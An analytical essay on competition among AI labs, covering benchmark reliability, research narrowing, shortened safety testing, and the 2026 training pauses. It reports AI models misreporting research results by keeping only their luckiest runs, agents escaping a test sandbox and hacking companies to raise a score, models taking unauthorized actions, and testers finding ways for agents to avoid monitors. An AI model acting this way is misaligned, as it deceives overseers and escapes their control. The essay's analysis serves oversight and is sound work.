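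Reasoning models therefore spread mostly because labs were responding to a proven result. Competition probably made them respond faster, since a lab without a reasoning model would have looked weak on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Herding might still have influenced what the labs gave up to pursue reasoning. Dropping other promising projects without testing them would be a sign of herding, but labs rarely announce the projects they abandon.

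Labs expect their rivals to copy them. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment of its research to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Such secrecy slows the spread of working methods, but it also leaves rivals to guess at the evidence from each other's spending and announcements.

### A shared goal that nobody has reached

Leading labs now share the goal of automating AI research, and in this case they are following one another with much less proof. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

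*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can make a research discovery without such direction. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human authors, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper or had internet access.

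Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, it achieved 15% of that gain, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' reports overstated their results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which is the same as publishing only the best of 27 leaderboard scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. A lab that relied on such reports without having people check them would become too optimistic about its progress.

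Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training and still didn't match its result. This suggests carrying out a research idea is also hard for AI.

The test covers a single discovery, and its standard is high because it compares Sol with a human method that was good enough to publish and leaves out the human projects that failed. If most human attempts fail, a randomly chosen team might not have done much better than Sol. Owen and Bye also expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

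### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason for such a gap is that the training that produced reasoning models depends on rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and much harder when the task is to choose a worthwhile research question. Benchmarks have the same bias toward checkable tasks, because test designers also need answers they can mark.

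*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies in which researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper and let them work for six days. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. Newsroom America reported a similar result from METR's recent tests, in which models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. These findings are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeating the same open-ended tests over time. Kapoor also helped write *The Leaderboard Illusion*, so the two critiques of benchmarks are not entirely independent.

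OpenAI's agents have uneven abilities, according to the company's own records. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). An agent that finishes fewer than half of such research tasks alone may still be useful, but calling it a "research intern" might lead an investor to expect more.

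The gap looks much wider if the work has to be reliable. Naam, who cast doubt on recent forecasts by comparing benchmarks with company data, estimates from benchmark scores that the best model on September 1 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. At the same success rate, he puts the task length at about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes in Google's. This can be consistent with the 46% figure if agents sometimes succeed at long tasks but fail at many short ones. Part of the gap may come from assignments that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of real assignments were impossible, even a perfect worker could not exceed 80% success.

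Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every move. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize its earlier moves, the score rose to 38.3%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

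AI's results on real problems are strong evidence that high benchmark scores are not mostly an illusion. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (OpenAI's *The work now within reach*). A researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a 30-year-old assumption about a standard statistical method for limiting false discoveries (The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*). The person who prompted Anthropic's model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis was not a mathematician and left the mathematical approach to the model. Nobody had already written down the answers to these problems, so the models can't have memorized them.

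However, these successes are on the checkable side of the gap, because mathematicians can check a proof. They show that AI can answer very difficult questions, but people still chose the questions.

Older research also suggests that progress on benchmarks carries over to practical work. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in 2024 that they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. In an experiment by Ali Merali the same year, 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 language models or with none. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished tasks about 12% faster and their translations received better grades. Merali compared models by computing power rather than benchmark scores, but models trained with more computing power usually score higher on benchmarks.

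These findings are compatible with the evidence of a gap, because a test can rank models correctly and still overstate what they can do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both may well be more useful than their predecessors. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried them and four other models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

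A score also depends on which questions the designers chose. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark around the fields where they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue, and the best model scored 12%. A week later, Fable 5.2 scored 74% on Humanity's Last Exam. An investor who saw only one of these scores could conclude that AI had barely started on valuable work or had nearly finished it, depending on which score it was.

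Benchmarks are most likely to inflate expectations about whole jobs and open-ended research. Labs have less excuse for this mistake than investors because they can watch their own agents fail. Outside forecasters depend more on the scores. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled was based partly on a faster rise in a benchmark index.

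### Has AI research narrowed?

Critics have worried for years that competition for high scores makes AI research more uniform. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several of these criticisms. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarking had helped turn AI research into a monoculture, in which one way of judging ideas displaced the others. In an earlier analysis of AI papers, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential.

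That analysis came before ChatGPT, and labs now publish less of their work, so counting papers may miss both copied projects and unusual ones. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans studied natural scientists who use AI, rather than AI researchers, in a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026. They examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics as a group. AI seems to draw scientists toward questions that already have plenty of data.

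AI researchers may also be drawn toward the same research directions as they hand more of their work to the same few models. Scientific American reported that two teams working separately with GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the same result in cryptography. One researcher guided the model in two-hour stretches, while the other team used its own system for proposing and criticizing solutions. They might have chosen the same problem anyway, since it was already well known in their field. But if many researchers ask the same model for ideas, they may start to make the same mistakes.

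### What more variety would be worth

The value of variety depends on how much researchers already know. Suppose five labs want to reach some goal, and each of five untried approaches has an independent 30% chance of working. If all the labs choose the same approach, and extra labs don't improve its chances, the goal has a 30% chance of success. If each lab tries a different approach, the chance that at least one works is

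1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

After a result like o1, one approach is clearly better than the rest. If it has a 60% chance of working and the best alternative has a 10% chance, moving one lab to the alternative raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to only 64%.

Competition discourages even that one lab from switching. Suppose the labs whose approaches work share a prize equally. A lab that joins the other four on the favored approach has an expected share of 12%. If it tries the alternative, it wins the whole prize when only the alternative works (a 4% chance) and a fifth of the prize when both work (a 6% chance), for an expected share of about 5%. All five labs therefore choose the same approach, even though they judge the odds correctly and none is copying the others' beliefs.

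More variety in research directions has both costs and benefits for safety. In the example with untried approaches, variety makes a powerful system much more likely, which could leave less time to prepare. When all the labs build the same kind of system, safety researchers have only one kind to understand, and a safeguard developed at one lab may work at the others. But an undetected flaw in that kind of system could affect every lab at once.

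## How labs have changed their testing and safety commitments

Models of capability races predict that labs will take fewer precautions when rivals are close, but a lab that tests an AI system for less time rarely explains why. In at least seven cases since 2023, rivals may have influenced a lab's safety practices or release schedule. The best evidence of such influence is a statement by the lab itself, followed by reports from insiders and then by timing alone.

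| Date | What changed | Evidence that rivals were a reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Google planned faster reviews of AI products after ChatGPT | Reported by insiders |
| May 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week and released it the day before a Google event | Inferred from timing |
| February–August 2025 | OpenAI, Google and xAI published safety reports weeks after releases | Inferred from timing |
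| April 2025 | OpenAI gave some safety testers days instead of months | Reported by insiders |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release | Stated by the lab |
| December 2025 | OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT | Reported by insiders, with no known effect on safety testing |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own | Stated by the lab |

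### Two code reds

In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. A month later, the paper described internal slides in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and proposed a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg then reported that a manager, Jen Gennai, had overruled staff who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

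Google had already built a chatbot like ChatGPT and held it back, so it can't have learned much from ChatGPT's release about what language models could do. But the release did show that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and that a rival could use one to threaten Google's search business. Google's response therefore looks more like a reaction to competition than the result of a copied belief about AI's abilities.

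OpenAI declared a code red on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. According to press reports of his memo, Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to delay other projects such as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later and published a safety report the same day. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. The episode shows how quickly a lab can redirect its staff in response to a rival's success, but there is no good evidence that the code red shortened safety testing.

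### From six months to a few days

The best-known report of a lab shortening its safety testing appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), it drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who described a less thorough process with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now had only days for new models, sometimes less than a week. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gave the same account. All three articles summarized the Financial Times report, so they count as one source.

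The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. METR has disclosed how long before release it received access to several of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Release | Time before release | Who had that time |
|---|---|---|---|
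| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | OpenAI's staff and outside experts |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About one week | OpenAI's staff, for tests of catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About one week | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | About three weeks | METR; some other testers had less than a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About four weeks | METR |

These figures aren't enough to establish a trend. The six months for GPT-4 included work to make the model safer, while METR's times cover only how long one outside group had access, and that time increased during 2025. Labs don't routinely publish when a model was ready to test, so outsiders can't calculate the full testing window. There is also too little information to compare OpenAI with Google or Anthropic.

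More frequent releases also make testing windows look shorter. Suppose a lab used to release one model a year after 24 weeks of tests, and now releases six a year after 2 weeks of tests each. Its testing time per model has fallen by a factor of twelve, but its total testing time per year has only halved, to 12 weeks. That may be enough if each new model differs little from the last, but it may be far too little if one is suddenly much more capable.

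Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had helped reduce its testing time, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI's new safety framework combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. Automated tests can run thousands of prepared questions overnight, but they mostly detect dangers that somebody thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

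The Financial Times's sources described less thorough work, rather than faster work of the same quality, and pointed to competition. This suggests that automation doesn't fully explain the change. But the sources may have seen only part of the process, and people who are unhappy with a change are more likely to talk to a journalist.

Late safety reports are weaker evidence of competitive pressure than short tests are. OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, in February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. Google took about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4 that summer. Google called its release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. None of the three companies attributed the delay to a rival. A late report doesn't necessarily mean late testing, but until it is published,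 outsiders can't check the tests of a model that people are already using.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, has explicitly taken rivals into account since April 2025. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements," OpenAI wrote. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to make sure the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

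A lab can reasonably argue for relaxing its safeguards if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, because withholding that help may then prevent few attacks. But the argument becomes dangerous when several labs act on it. Suppose a careless lab's model creates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each of four other labs would add 1 percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 14%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk protects against this only if OpenAI considers how other labs will respond.

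OpenAI loosened another part of the framework at the same time. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This change was based on a judgment about the danger and did not depend on any rival's release.

Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if it could not keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the more demanding industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

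Anthropic argued that if careful labs stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore changed its policy because of a prediction about its rivals, before any rival had forced it to. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor.

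The new policy still includes two promises to delay development, and both depend on what Anthropic knows about other labs. They apply only to highly capable models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until it matches them.

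Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careful and another is careless, or one in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. A lab has the most reason to cut corners in those conditions. Other checks apply if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks from other labs' models. It then has to explain the comparison, and its board and the trust that oversees the company have to approve the decision. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in the version that took effect in July.

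Anthropic has also loosened its policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between comprehensive risk assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough ones.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a locked test environment onto the open internet. They hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then took a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

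OpenAI announced the pause on August 18. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It had also been unable to rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release.

The new safeguards take up computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A lab with a fixed supply of chips can therefore do about 17% less of that work, since 1/1.2 is 0.83. Over a year, this reduces the lab's work by far more than a two-week pause would.

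OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In November, OpenAI said the pause had lasted from September 20 to October 1 and connected it to a research model that had gained limited internet access.

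A pause in training does not stop a company from releasing models it has already trained. The French news report *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (Le Recul, 2026) notes that OpenAI released a new model with a critical cybersecurity rating four days after announcing the September pause. But OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that week. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which increased the risk of unauthorized behavior.

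Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it too had paused some training. It had stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions in tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some of those environments were still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the company had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

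Anthropic's most costly delay came later. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving better security and alignment as the main reasons. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Of these decisions, this is the clearest case of a lab giving itself more time to prepare before something went wrong.

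The July incidents also suggest that longer testing isn't always safer. The models did their damage during tests, before release, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards as part of the procedure, so running the same tests for longer would have prolonged the exposure. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

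### Reviews and restricted releases

Since the pauses, OpenAI has added reviews at more stages of development. Staff have to review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. They also prepare safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

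OpenAI and Anthropic have both released some models to selected partners first, and OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools. A restricted release lets a lab watch how people use a model before making it widely available. The lab can also earn money and announce a new product, so it gives up less than it would by delaying the release for the same length of time.

Outside groups have gained more access, but they often see a model late. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. The model that the report covered, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been on sale for three months. Such a review can improve the next decision, but it comes too late to allow more time for testing that model before release.

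Evaluators who work inside a lab can find problems earlier. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. One METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, ran the test and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of its employees.

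Government testing is harder to judge. A June 2026 executive order asked labs to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models before release. *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the order asked for a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land attributes the change to pressure from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. This is the only case here in which an investor reportedly helped shorten a review, and the review was to be done by the government, not a lab.

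The administration had not published the rules for these tests by early November, although ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release them in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the month the government uses for testing, or what happens when a model does badly.

### Did rivals slow down or speed up?

In August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic had restricted some of its own training after the July incidents, which it disclosed about two weeks later. OpenAI's staff could easily have concluded that their main rival was going ahead at full speed when it had partly slowed down too.

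The two labs probably slowed down because they had similar evidence, not because they were copying each other. Both had seen their own models misbehave, and a British government institute had reported unauthorized actions by models from both companies. As of September 2, they were the only leading labs to have disclosed such pauses, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

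There is no clear sign that anyone sped up to take advantage of the pauses, but the available data would hardly show it if they had. At the usual pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lab that stopped all progress for two weeks would fall behind by about half a point, which is too little to notice. A six-week stop would put it only 1.6 points behind. Labs also release models months after they begin training them, so autumn releases are weak evidence of what rivals did in August or September. To find out, an auditor would need to see when each lab started its training runs and how much computing power it used.

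Anthropic's latest delay will be a better test because it is longer. Amodei describes the six-week delay as substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. Anthropic also didn't have a comfortable lead, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Anthropic's best model on the Epoch index by mid-November. OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* on the day Amodei announced the delay, but doing so did not require it to slow down.

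### Competition, investors or a shared belief

Investors gave OpenAI reasons not to pause in August. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to the Chinese news report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic, whose revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. They still slowed some of their work despite the pressure from investors.

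Safety may not have been the only reason for slowing down. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios he thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some online commentators suspected that labs might use safety to explain away disappointing training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is doing this, but a company looking for an excuse would probably choose one less damaging to its reputation than its agents hacking other companies.

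The belief that labs most likely share is that none of them can slow down alone without falling too far behind. In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said they would support a pause only if their rivals did. Anthropic wrote the same idea into its policy in February. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which cited "intense competitive pressure" and asked the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development.

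These statements are not independent, because the employees all signed the same text, OpenAI helped shape its wording, and Amodei was among the signatories. But the labs could also have reached the same view separately, since anyone who thinks through a race between two companies can see that slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage.

The later pauses suggest that labs had overestimated how much short delays would hurt them. OpenAI paused twice and still had one of the two leading models in November. Anthropic chose a six-week delay that its own policy did not require. A six-month pause could be much more damaging, so labs may still be right about the kind of slowdown that many of the signatories want. The belief that delays are damaging can also be self-fulfilling, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where labs may race only because each expects the other to.

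This is a belief about rivals, which is different from expecting too much of AI. There is no public evidence in any of the seven cases that a lab reduced its safety work because it had copied an inflated view of what AI could do or earn. Competition is enough to explain Google's code red and the rival clause in OpenAI's framework. The short tests at OpenAI could reflect competition, automation or both. Inflated expectations might still have contributed by making the lead seem more valuable, as the racing models predict, but proving this would require internal documents, such as records showing that managers shortened a test after raising their estimate of the value of leading, even though no rival had moved closer.

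### Audits and the problem of slowing down alone

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors a month before it is clear exactly what the auditors should check.

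The accord is not a plan for a slowdown. Days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." Amodei wants Congress to go further and pass a law with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

Even so, audits could make it easier for a lab to slow down. Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only when it has strong evidence that its close competitors are careful, which it currently has little way of getting. A credible auditor could provide that evidence for the five other companies. But the promise covers every competitor that will soon have a highly capable model, and no Chinese lab has signed the accord. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so whether the promise covers Chinese labs depends on what Anthropic counts as "soon."
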